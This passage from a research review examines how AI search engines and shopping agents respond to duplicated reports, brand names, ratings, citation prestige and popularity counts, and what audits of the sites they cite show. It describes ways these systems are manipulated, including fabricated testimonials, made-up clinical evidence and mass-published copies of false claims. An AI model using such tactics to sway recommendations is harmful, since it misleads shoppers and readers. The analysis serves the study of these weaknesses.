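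Another drawback of using only the earliest report is that two later ones may disagree with it. Taking the majority view within each source would more than halve the error when reports err independently. Shao and colleagues also tried a note without numbers, which explained that copies and rewordings add nothing but that other reports from the same source may add something. The note never raised any model's error by more than 0.0002, and on average it reduced error by less than 0.002.

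Kawada and Kellis describe a related problem with outside evidence in general. The same imperfect source can improve a weak model's answers but worsen a strong model's. A remedy tested on a small model may therefore harm a larger one.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

Software can also remove copies before the model sees them, so this approach doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated stream of news. A small model learned from reports that arrived over 30 days and contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones. Half of the true claims had only one original source each, while every false claim had one original report and ten exact copies. Either a simple counting rule or a larger model acting as a judge had to approve each claim before the small model learned it. The judge saw either every report so far or just one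 from each group of detected copies.

| Method of approval | True claims accepted | Copied false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% |
| Two groups of copies | 50% | 57% |
| phi4, seeing all reports | 51% | 57% |
| phi4, seeing one report per group | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing all reports | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing one report per group | 67% | 47% |

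Requiring three reports was the worst method, since it approved every copied falsehood and rejected most true claims. Counting groups of copies was better but still fragile. The simulated detector missed 8% of copies, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

1 − 0.92^10 = 57%.

A single missed copy was enough to look like a second source, so someone who wants to spread a false claim can defeat this rule by publishing more copies.

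Showing a judge only one report per group reduced the share of copied falsehoods it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across four judges, and reduced the share of true claims it accepted by no more than about four points. This helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because Flash already accepted most claims after a single report.

The detector recognized 92% of copies with light edits of the kind newspapers make to agency stories. But when three language models each rewrote 200 articles in new words, it recognized none of the 600 results.

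Metales and colleagues therefore tried a method that ignores wording and compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in two reports. It treats the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items are new. A rewrite usually keeps these details, while a reporter who works separately tends to find another witness or figure. The method recognized 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the method recognized 74% of them.

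The researchers then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both detectors on them. With one report per group, phi4 accepted 14% of the reworded falsehoods, down from 67%. It accepted 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Llama improved by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, because it had accepted those claims due to repetition. The method did not help when two outlets agreed to publish the same falsehood in separately written articles.

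Keeping only one report from each group can also discard useful details. Liu and colleagues suggest merging reports from the same source into one record and removing exact duplicates. In their experiments, a record with all four passages from a document was 3 to 30 percentage points more persuasive than a record with only one, so the additional content still had an effect. However, the software has to identify correctly which reports share a source. If it merges separate sources by mistake, their combined influence falls, as it did when Liu and colleagues merged four separate sources.

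### Working out where a claim came from

In every experiment where models handled copies well, the researchers had supplied information about the copies' origin. Shao and colleagues stated the correlations, Zhang and colleagues described who had passed on which observation, and Krishna and colleagues labelled the trials. In the news experiment, the researchers also supplied the note and table that worked. An AI search engine normally has to infer the origin of copies from the pages it finds.

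Shared sources are particularly hard to detect in ordinary journalism. When Metales and colleagues applied their test of names and figures to 63 pairs of articles that shared a source, such as an agency story or interview, it recognized only 17%. Journalists who rewrite a press release often add background and figures, so the result resembles separate reporting. In reviews that draw on a magazine's test, this kind of rewriting is probably a more common problem than AI rewriting, which mostly keeps the original details.

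Clues outside the main text can also suggest that reports share a source. An article may credit a news agency, two websites may have the same owner, or a group of articles may appear within hours of a press release. Shared mistakes are another clue, because independent reporters are unlikely to misspell the same name in the same way. A search engine that can open further pages could follow links from a review to the original test. But some pages hide or omit their sources, and as Bara's proof shows, it may be impossible to tell from the reports alone whether they are independent.

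Developers may start to train models to rely on independent sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a grading scheme that checks whether an answer relies on at least two sources and, separately, whether those sources are independent. This would avoid rewarding a model just for citing more pages. But the grader still has to detect when sources share an origin, and it may miss the same cases the model does.

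An engine can also mislead a shopper if it wrongly treats two runners' separate complaints about a broken sole as copies, because a real defect may then look like a single bad pair.

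## Experiments with names, prestige labels and popularity counts

Popularity can reach a model through its prompt in ways other than copied text. Product pages and search results also contain brand names, star ratings, review counts and citation counts. Researchers can isolate the effect of one of these by changing it and keeping the rest of the page the same.

### One page under different names

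Monaco and colleagues ran such an experiment with 24 of the shopping questions from their audit. For each question, they took one product page from each of five brands' official sites and asked four models to rank the pages, with web search off. They changed only the names on one page and left the other four pages as they were. For the question about running shoes, the page they changed came from ASICS. In addition to the original, they gave the models versions with the names of Nike, which more people search for than ASICS; Mizuno, which fewer people search for; and Kervino, which doesn't exist.

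| Names compared on the same page | Average gain, in places out of five | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product over invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand over invented brand, both with an invented product name | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less-known real brand over invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Better-known real brand over less-known real brand | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |

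The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true name and 3.65 under an invented one. For comparison, moving it from last to first in the prompt improved its rank by 0.27 places. All four models ranked the page higher under its true name, by between 0.24 places (DeepSeek V3.2) and 0.57 places (GPT-5.5).

Only the bottom row tests popularity. The better-known brand typically had about 240 times as many Google searches as the less-known one, but its name brought no significant gain, though the interval includes a popularity effect of up to about a fifth of a place. The experiment therefore shows an advantage for being known at all, but not for being more popular. Even the less-known brands had appeared in the audit's answers, so none was unknown to all the engines.

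The comparison between Nike and Mizuno is fair because a page written for ASICS would look no odder under one name than the other. In 15 of the questions, the researchers could also use the other brands' real product names, such as the Nike Pegasus 41, but this didn't change the result. When shown a page with the names removed, the models identified the original brand in 38% of attempts, but its advantage was no larger on the pages they recognized more often.

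In the audit, by contrast, the engines named popular brands more often than obscure ones. Both results can be right if popularity mainly affects which brands a model considers, because the ranking experiment already included all five pages in the prompt.

An invented brand is also an extreme case. A small company founded after the model's training would be just as unfamiliar to the model without search, but with search the model might find reviews of its products or a record of the company.

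### Ties that the famous name always wins

The advantage of a known name looks much larger in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026). Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand's name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

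The 100% result is compatible with the smaller effect in the page-ranking experiment. When ten products are otherwise identical, the name is the only reason to choose one, so even a slight preference can decide every choice. The result shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. The pages that Monaco and colleagues used also differed in content, so the name was not the only reason to prefer one.

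To measure the strength of the preference, Chu and Hou gave the invented brand an advantage and recorded how often it won.

| Type of advantage | No advantage | Smallest advantage tested |
|---|---|---|
| Higher star rating | 6.0% | 64.3% |
| Lower price | 3.6% | 66.8% |
| More reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% |

They estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. They got these figures by drawing a straight line between the two columns. The smallest advantages they tested work out to 0.1 stars, a 10% discount and twice as many reviews.

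The averages also combine very different results from different models. With the smallest lead in ratings, the invented brand won 92% of the time in GPT-4o mini and 83% in Gemini, but only 22% in Claude. With larger leads, Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5%, so the invented brand never won a majority of its choices despite the better rating.

In another test, Chu and Hou made products clearly good, medium or clearly bad on price, rating and reviews. These differences explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, and the brand name explained 1.2%. But these percentages depend on how much the researchers made the products differ. Among medium products, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and invented ones 5.6. In a market where the leading moisturizers all have about 4.5 stars, the name could explain much more than 1.2% of the variation.

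A familiar name also doesn't help a product that is left out of the prompt. When simple retrieval software picked five of the ten products by how closely their text matched the request, it always left out the real brand, so the models never recommended it.

Sellers can also break a tie by adding claims to their descriptions. With testimonials from supposed customers, an invented brand beat the real one in 51% of trials, but in only 7% with Claude. With made-up clinical evidence, it won 73%. But when all nine invented brands made such claims, the products were tied again and the real brand won 94%. When Monaco and colleagues rewrote their pages in a clearer or more authoritative style without adding facts, a page's rank improved by only 0.02 places. The skincare descriptions therefore probably succeeded because of their new claims rather than a persuasive style.

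### Star ratings and review counts

Some AI agents can now choose and buy products for people, and several experiments have tested what affects their choices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. For 14 of the models, a higher star rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. When the ratings were equal, the models relied heavily on price.

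Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They took the listings from Amazon and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products with higher ratings and more reviews, though to very different degrees. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top also multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4 for Claude, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini.

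In one test, the agents chose among listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated listing in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it.

When a model responds to a count, it can amplify popularity greatly. In Chu and Hou's experiment, doubling the number of reviews raised the invented brand's share of recommendations from 4.2% to 79.7%, which multiplies its odds by about 90. This corresponds to an amplification exponent of about 6.5, because 2^6.5 is about 90. Adding more reviews raised the share only to about 90%, so no single exponent fits the whole range. The 6.5 estimate also applies only to products that are otherwise identical.

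When several models serve a market, purchases may be less concentrated than any single model's choices. Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25%. But they also found stapler brands that none of the three models ever chose.

### Prestige labels on scientific papers

Searches for scientific papers involve prestige as well as popularity. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers in answer to a research question. Each entry gave the paper's title, abstract, journal or conference, and citation count, along with its authors' names, institutions and h-indexes. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least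 h citations each.

The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but changed the other details. They swapped these details between papers with high and low prestige, such as a leading conference paper cited 767 times and a paper from a minor publication cited 60 times. Separately, they gave papers of middling prestige the details of elite ones, including three to five times as many citations.

Exchanging the details changed 39.2% of recommendations overall, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Inflating the details changed 21.7%.

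These rates overstate the influence of prestige. The models ran at their default settings, which make their choices partly random, and they answered each version of a question only once. Some recommendations would therefore have changed even with the same details. Each group's share of recommendations is better evidence, because random changes wouldn't systematically favour one group of papers. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details, but only 32.5% after the exchange. Inflation had a much weaker effect, raising the share of recommendations that went to papers with middling prestige from 20.8% to 22.8%.

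The experiment provides only weak evidence about citation counts, so it is better evidence about prestige than about popularity. When inflation changed a recommendation, 68.2% of the new choices had a higher overall prestige score, but only 51.4% had a higher citation count, which is no better than chance. In a pilot with three small models, where all ten entries had the same title and abstract, the place of publication had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indexes and then citations.

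Jinadu and colleagues also told the models to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstracts. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell by three quarters, from 31.6% to 7.6%. The share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell by less than a third, from 44.2% to 31.4%. This contrast looks larger than it is because some recommendations would have changed at random. If 20% would have changed anyway, the share that changed because of prestige fell by roughly half, from about 24% to 11%. Mentions still fell by a larger proportion, so a reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether prestige affected the choice.

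A milder instruction cut mentions to 13.4% but left the share of changed recommendations almost as high, at 41.9%. Among the three commercial models, the share rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Unlike the stronger instruction, the milder one didn't tell the models to ignore where a paper was published, which was the strongest influence in the pilot. This omission may partly explain why the milder instruction worked so poorly.

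### A private clue and other people's choices

Popularity can also reach a model as a list of other people's decisions, as in the theory of information cascades. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine models each received a private clue and the choices of one to three advisers. In the medical task, a model chose between two illnesses. Its private clue was a symptom that pointed to the right illness 66.7% of the time, and each adviser was right equally often.

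The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each piece of information. A weight of 1 is correct if the clue and the advisers are independent. The last column shows how accurate the advisers would have to be to justify the weight they received.

| Task | Actual accuracy of clue and advisers | Weight of private clue | Weight of each adviser | Adviser accuracy implied by the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
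| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

The models relied too much on other people's choices only in the legal task, where all the information was weak. Even there, they treated an adviser who was right 55% of the time as if the adviser were right 58% of the time. When the private clue conflicted with a single adviser, so that the evidence was evenly balanced, the models followed the adviser 60% of the time in the legal task, 46% in the medical task and 39% in the investment task. Describing the advisers as humans or as AI systems made no difference.

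According to the paper, uncertainty makes models conform to the group. The models may instead have treated every adviser as right about 60% of the time, regardless of its actual accuracy. That would lead them to trust weak advisers too much and strong ones too little, but it wouldn't explain why they gave the private clue less weight than the advisers in the legal task. Each level of accuracy also appeared in only one subject, so the legal setting itself could have affected the results.

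This experiment's benchmark counts every adviser as an independent source, so it doesn't test whether models can recognize a cascade. A model with a perfect score could still treat agreement among many advisers who copied one another as overwhelming evidence.

### Markets made of models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the Music Lab experiment so that the models' own choices created the popularity counts. They used 48 new AI-generated songs and gave the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent was a copy of a model with an invented background and taste in music. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

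The researchers repeated this with 13 models. For each model, they created one world without counts, eight that showed counts and listed titles in random order, and eight that listed the most recommended songs first. Each world with counts had 720 agents.

In all 13 models, popularity counts shifted recommendations away from the songs that agents preferred without them, and parallel worlds had different hits. When titles were in random order, every model's worlds differed more from one another than the worlds in Music Lab did. When the most recommended songs came first, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to produce markets that were more predictable and closer to the agents' independent preferences.

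Early luck had a lasting effect. When popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal when no counts were shown, in all 13 models. In Music Lab, popularity tended to match appeal more closely over time, but with the models the average change in this match was close to zero when popular songs came first. Longer runs might have shown some correction.

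The limit of four songs probably contributed to these results. A title gives little idea of how good a song is, so the count was often the best clue to which lyrics were worth reading. A song that no agent opened could not gain a recommendation. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 songs, the effects became smaller, though the main patterns remained. An AI search engine that reads only a few pages has a similar problem.

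The comparison with people is less certain. Music Lab's visitors heard recordings, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. The models' worlds also contained only copies of one model. In a mixed market, different models might correct one another's mistakes.

### The objection that the design creates the herd

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that many experiments with groups of language models create the behaviour they report. Its audit covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. Given the instructions used in these simulations, six recent models correctly identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. A model that recognizes a famous conformity experiment may simply produce the expected result.

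The paper also repeats a study by Cho and colleagues (2025), in which a model answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had chosen each option. In the new version, the model took part in a round-table discussion and had to work out the other agents' opinions from what they said. Herding weakened, and in some conditions disappeared. The odds that a model changed its answer were 1.54 times as high in one version as in the other, roughly the difference between a 40% chance and a 30% chance.

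Two of the paper's objections apply to the experiment with private clues. The models in that experiment read a list of choices that the researchers had written, and the task closely follows a well-known laboratory design. The first objection applies less to the song experiment, because the counts came from the agents' own decisions. But the agents still saw totals instead of talking to one another, and some models may have recognized Music Lab.

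The objections are most serious for claims about human society, the paper's main target. Shopping assistants do read star ratings and review counts, so a prompt that displays these numbers is a realistic test of how models respond to them. Besides making the task more realistic, the discussion version makes the majority less visible, because opinions are scattered through a conversation instead of totalled in one line. That alone may have weakened herding. The repeated study shows that herding depends on how the information is presented, but it does not show that models ignore popularity counts when the counts are displayed.

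### When a popularity signal deserves weight

A model can be right to rely on a rating or a familiar name. For example, a known insurer has a record of paying claims, which an unknown name doesn't offer. How much weight the model should give these signals depends on how much they add to the information it already has.

Suppose one moisturizer is rated 0.1 stars higher than another, and individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star. With 50 independent reviews each, two equally good products would typically differ by 0.2 stars by chance, so the lead is very weak evidence of a real difference. With 5,000 each, as in Chu and Hou's listings, the typical chance difference is only 0.02 stars, so the lead almost certainly reflects a real difference in what reviewers think.

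Reviewers aren't fully independent, however, because they can see earlier ratings. A single false up-vote raised the final scores of comments on a news site. If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.01, 5,000 reviews are worth about 98 independent ones under the formula for dependent sources. The typical difference due to chance is then 0.14 stars, which is more than the lead. Ratings may also measure the wrong thing. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* cites De Langhe and colleagues (2016), who found that customer ratings often match objective tests poorly.

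A shopper learns even less from the number of reviews. If two products both average 4.5 stars, one from 5,000 reviews and the other from 10,000, the second average is slightly more precise, but there is almost no reason to think the second product is better. It may have more reviews only because it has been on sale longer.

Citations and publication venues can show whether other researchers found a paper useful or whether reviewers checked it, which an abstract doesn't. A model that gives them some weight when asked for the best paper could therefore be acting sensibly. That justification no longer applies once the user has told the model to ignore them, but in the experiment with altered details, prestige probably still had some influence after such an instruction.

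A shopper loses nothing when an assistant chooses the better-known of two equally good moisturizers. But if assistants always choose the better-known one, that brand gets nearly all the sales. Picking at random would serve each shopper just as well and give the unknown brand a chance to collect reviews.

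## Audits of AI search engines: brands named and sites cited

Audits of live AI search engines have found that the engines name well-known brands more often than little-known ones, but that most of the engines link to less-visited websites than Google's ordinary results do. Both findings can be true of the same answer, because a page that few people visit can recommend a famous brand.

### How often engines name popular brands

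Monaco and colleagues collected their 19,200 answers on one day in October 2026 and analysed 1,176 brands. Brands with more Google searches appeared in more answers in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. The most-searched fifth of brands had 1.4 to 2.8 times the average rate of mentions and citations. But a brand in that fifth appeared on average in only 1.2% to 5.3% of the answers about its sector, depending on the engine, compared with under 1% for a brand in the least-searched fifth. The percentages are low because each sector has about 300 brands and 20 different questions, and an answer about treadmills would not normally name a maker of tennis rackets.

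Turning on web search did not change this advantage overall. With search off, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of every hundred. With search on, the figure was 0.89, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two figures runs from −0.03 to 0.07. The advantage did change within individual sectors. GPT-5.5's figure rose from 0.71 to 1.52 for insurance and fell from 0.70 to 0.54 for travel. Perplexity hardly ever named an insurer with search off, and its figure for insurance rose from 0.06 to 0.97.

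Monaco and colleagues say their overall result suggests that an engine can name popular brands from memory even when it searches the web. The brands may instead come from the pages it finds, because training text and search results both come from the web and may favour the same brands. When an engine answered the same question more than once, answers with more similar search queries also named more similar brands, even after the researchers removed brand names from the queries. This is some evidence that the pages influence which brands are named, because the wording of a search would hardly matter if the brands came only from memory.

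### The exponent implied by the brand audit

Monaco and colleagues conclude that AI search engines reinforce a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. For the engines to amplify popularity, the exponent g would have to be above 1. The audit doesn't report an exponent, but its figures imply one. On average, a brand with ten times as many searches had a mention rate that was higher by 0.55 times the average rate for its engine and sector. A tenfold increase is 2.303 units on the natural logarithmic scale, so

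g ≈ 0.55 / 2.303 ≈ 0.24.

This conversion is exact if output is proportional to a power of popularity and the brands' search volumes form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and approximate otherwise. The same calculation gives an exponent for each engine with search turned on.

| Engine | Mentions of the brand | Citations of the brand's own site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 0.08 |
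| Perplexity Sonar | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.22 |

These exponents are all far below 1. At an exponent of 0.24, a brand with ten times as many Google searches gets about 1.7 times as many mentions. The engines mention popular brands more often, but by a smaller margin than those brands' lead in Google searches.

The true exponent could be higher, because search volume is an imperfect measure of popularity. For example, the engines often named Renault for cheap car hire, but most people who search for Renault are probably interested in its cars. Mismatches like this weaken the measured relationship. But if the true exponent were 1, they would have to account for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of search volume.

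A more serious problem is that the audit excludes brands the engines rarely or never mentioned. Monaco and colleagues also raised the threshold for inclusion from five mentions to ten, which removed almost a third of the data points. The gap per tenfold increase in searches then rose by about a fifth, from 0.87 to 1.05 answers per hundred. But the average mention rate must have risen by roughly 40%, since the removed brands had hardly any mentions, so popularity made less difference relative to the average. Adding the brands that no engine mentioned would probably raise the exponent, but we can't tell by how much because the audit has no popularity figures for them.

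The exponent of 0.24 therefore describes how engines divide mentions among brands they already name. Whether an engine names a brand at all may depend much more on popularity. This would fit the page-ranking experiment, in which a known name beat an invented one but a more famous name did not do significantly better than a less famous one.

The audit also has no comparison with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether a shopper who switches from Google to an AI search engine will see more or fewer famous brands.

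### How known brands enter a search

An engine can search by name for a brand it learned about in training. Of the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, its first search, written before it saw any web page, included 7% of the least-searched fifth and 45% of the most-searched fifth. For insurance brands, the shares were 1% and 8%.

Chen and Koudas (2026) tested this link more directly in *What Drives AI Citations?* They collected 158,099 answers over 90 days in two American markets: home internet, where a few large providers dominate, and proposal software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, where most vendors are small. They also asked GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind ChatGPT's answers, to recommend brands without searching. When the model named a brand this way, it included that brand in its searches for the same question 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands.

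In the home internet market, 28% of ChatGPT's search queries contained a brand that the user had not named. Only 3% did in the software market, where the model could name few of the vendors without searching, so ChatGPT usually ran a general search first and took the vendors' names from the results.

Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that weren't in the question had no cited page naming the brand. The Italian audit found at least one source containing the brand's name for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's mentions, but Chen and Koudas studied a smaller model and counted only the pages linked in the answer. ChatGPT typically read 26 pages and cited three, and 31% of its answers in the home internet market had no links. Many of the unsupported names may therefore come from pages it read but did not cite, so 46% is probably too high an estimate of the share that comes from memory.

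A model can also name brands that are missing from the text it was given. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts from web pages and asked it to rank well-known products, such as family cars. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings did not occur in any excerpt. Toyota and Honda almost always appeared in the excerpts, while Cadillac and Infiniti were often missing.

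### What a buyer's profile changes

In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, describing the buyer weakened the advantage of popular brands. One buyer in the sport sector was a parent of young children who had recently started exercising and wanted to spend as little as possible. Across all sectors, a tenfold increase in searches added 0.98 mentions per hundred answers when no buyer was described, and 0.80 with budget-conscious profiles like this one. The increase was 0.85 when the profile had a different attitude to price and 0.89 when it had a different family situation or level of experience, but the latter was not significantly different from having no profile.

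The change was larger in sport. With the budget-conscious parent profile, GPT-5.5's figure fell from 1.64 to 1.04 and Gemini's from 2.02 to 1.19. A profile gives the engine something other than fame to match. It also changes what the engine searches for. When the buyer had a tight budget, 86% to 96% of searches outside insurance included a word about price, compared with 25% to 46% without a profile.

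These figures don't prove that obscure brands gained mentions, because the effect would also shrink if answers with a profile named fewer brands. But the mention rate fell mainly among the most-searched brands.

### Links to less-visited websites

The evidence on websites points the other way. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI systems on 4,706 queries in September 2025. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 7,439 queries from December 2025 for which Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model all returned sources. Both studies looked up each site in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. In the table, the second column comes from the September study and the last two from the December study.

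| System | Sources among the million most popular sites | Sources among the 1,000 most popular sites | First source among the 1,000 most popular sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results | 89% | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| Google AI Overviews | 85% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o Search | 86% | – | – |
| GPT-4o with optional search | 81% | – | – |
| Perplexity Sonar | 84% | – | – |

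The AI systems used less popular sites by every measure in the table, but most of their links still went to the million most popular sites. The gaps were largest for the first source. This position matters because an AI Overview shows only three sources until the user asks for more.

GPT-4o with optional search is a partial exception. Among its links to the top million sites, the median popularity rank was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary Google results and 5,647 for Perplexity. But it searched so rarely that it averaged one link for every four queries. It also had the largest share of links outside the top million.

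It is uncertain whether AI Overviews link to popular sites more or less often than ordinary results do. The gap for the 1,000 most popular sites was only 1.3 percentage points, and Aral, Li and Zuo found the opposite, with Overviews linking to those sites more often. Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews cited YouTube and google.com more often than ordinary results did, but cited most other large sites less often. Google owns both sites, and they are among the most visited in the world, so the extra links to them partly hide the drop in links to other large sites when all popular sites are counted together.

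Gemini seems to favor smaller sites partly because many popular ones block it. Many popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, block the crawler setting that lets Gemini use their pages as sources. Facebook, Yelp and Tripadvisor do too, and Gemini never cited any of these sites. In a further analysis that accounted for blocking, Grossman and colleagues found that both Gemini and AI Overviews were still less likely than ordinary search to use popular sites.

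### How much the sources overlap with Google's

The AI systems' sources also differ greatly from Google's ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average similarity to ordinary results was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. At 0.18, two lists of nine pages would share between two and three pages.

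AI systems cite some websites that rank far down in Google's results and others that don't appear there. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites in AI Overviews were missing from Google's first ten results, and 27% were missing from the first 100. Chen and colleagues compared the websites AI systems cited for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products with those in Google's first ten results. The overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity.

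AI systems may also choose different pages than Google does from the same websites. Chen and Koudas put ChatGPT's search queries into Google and found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved did not appear in Google's first 50 results. But 51% of those pages came from websites that did appear there.

Ordinary search engines also have low overlap with each other. In a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found that the ordinary results of Google and Bing overlapped less than Google's ordinary results did with its AI systems. Low overlap doesn't show that an engine favours obscure sites, since the engine could replace one famous site with another.

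Wikipedia is a popular site that does well in AI search. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 questions to several systems. Encyclopedias and reference works supplied 27.3% of the citations from GPT-4o mini with search, but only about 10% of those from Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews. Wikipedia was the most-cited site in all three. The questions date from around 2018 and are mostly factual, so they favor encyclopedias more than shopping questions would.

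Huang and colleagues also estimated how much of an answer each source supported. Within an answer, Wikipedia supported more of the content than the average source, by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 5.4 for AI Overviews. Social media and forums supported 22.1 points less than average in AI Overviews, so a linked Reddit thread may add little to the text. But the method favours long pages, because it counts only the best-matching passage on each page and a long page has more passages to choose from. When they averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Some of Wikipedia's advantage may therefore also come from page length.

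### What gets a page cited

Chen and Koudas sent their questions to the same models again through interfaces that list the search results, to see which pages an engine reads before it answers. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

A source's position alone can affect how often a model cites it. In a controlled test with eight sources in varying order, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited sources about equally often in every position.

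Popular websites had only a modest advantage. Differences between websites accounted for 13% of the variation in how often ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited a page in the home internet market, and differences between pages of the same website accounted for the rest. For ChatGPT, how often and how high its search returned a page explained 32% of this variation, while the page's own features explained only 2.8%. The most helpful features were a title and a paragraph that closely matched the questions. Blocks of frequently asked questions, which consultants often recommend, seemed to help only because they were more common on websites that engines already cited often.

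Links from other sites, the classic sign of a popular page, mattered more for Gemini than for ChatGPT. Among pages on the same website, those with one standard deviation more linking sites had 33.7% more citations from Gemini and 3.7% more from ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas counted the links after recording the citations, so some pages may have gained links because an engine cited them.

ChatGPT was also more likely to cite websites that its model could name from memory. Their odds of being cited were 1.6 times those of other websites at the same position in the search results.

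### How little-visited pages can favour famous brands

An engine can use obscure pages and still recommend famous brands if many of those pages name the same ones. Suppose an engine reads ten running blogs with few visitors. Each blog has a 60% chance of naming shoe A and a 20% chance of naming shoe B, and the engine recommends every shoe that appears on at least five of them. It recommends A in 83% of its answers and B in 3%. A's lead of 3 to 1 on the blogs grows to about 25 to 1 in the answers, an amplification exponent of almost 3.

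*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing evidence. The researchers, who work for a company in Beijing, put 614 questions to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen and compared the brands on the cited pages with those in the answers. Only 8.3% of the brands on cited pages appeared in the answers. The share rose from 2.1% for brands named on only one cited page to 59.9% for those named on 11 or more.

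The second figure is about 28 times the first. The implied exponent is 1.4 if the brands in the top group appeared on 11 pages on average, and 1.1 if they appeared on 20. The answers therefore seem to give a leading brand a slightly larger lead than it has in the cited pages. The number of pages also predicted inclusion better than the sites' search visibility scores did. The pattern held separately for brands that were rare, fairly common and very common in the data, so overall frequency doesn't explain it.

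Relevance could still explain the link between cited pages and answers, since a brand that suits the question well will appear on more of the cited pages and also deserves a place in the answer. Zhen and colleagues also counted pages rather than independent sources.

An exponent above 1 here is compatible with the 0.24 from the Italian audit, because it compares answers with cited pages, while the 0.24 compares answers with Google searches. If the step from Google searches to pages has exponent g₁ and the step from pages to answers has exponent g₂, the overall exponent is g₁ × g₂. With a total of 0.24 and a second step of 1.2, the first step would be 0.2. Mentions in the pages would then be much more evenly spread than Google searches, and the engine would make them slightly less even in its answers. The figures come from different countries and engines, so this calculation shows only that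 flattening and amplification can occur in the same process.

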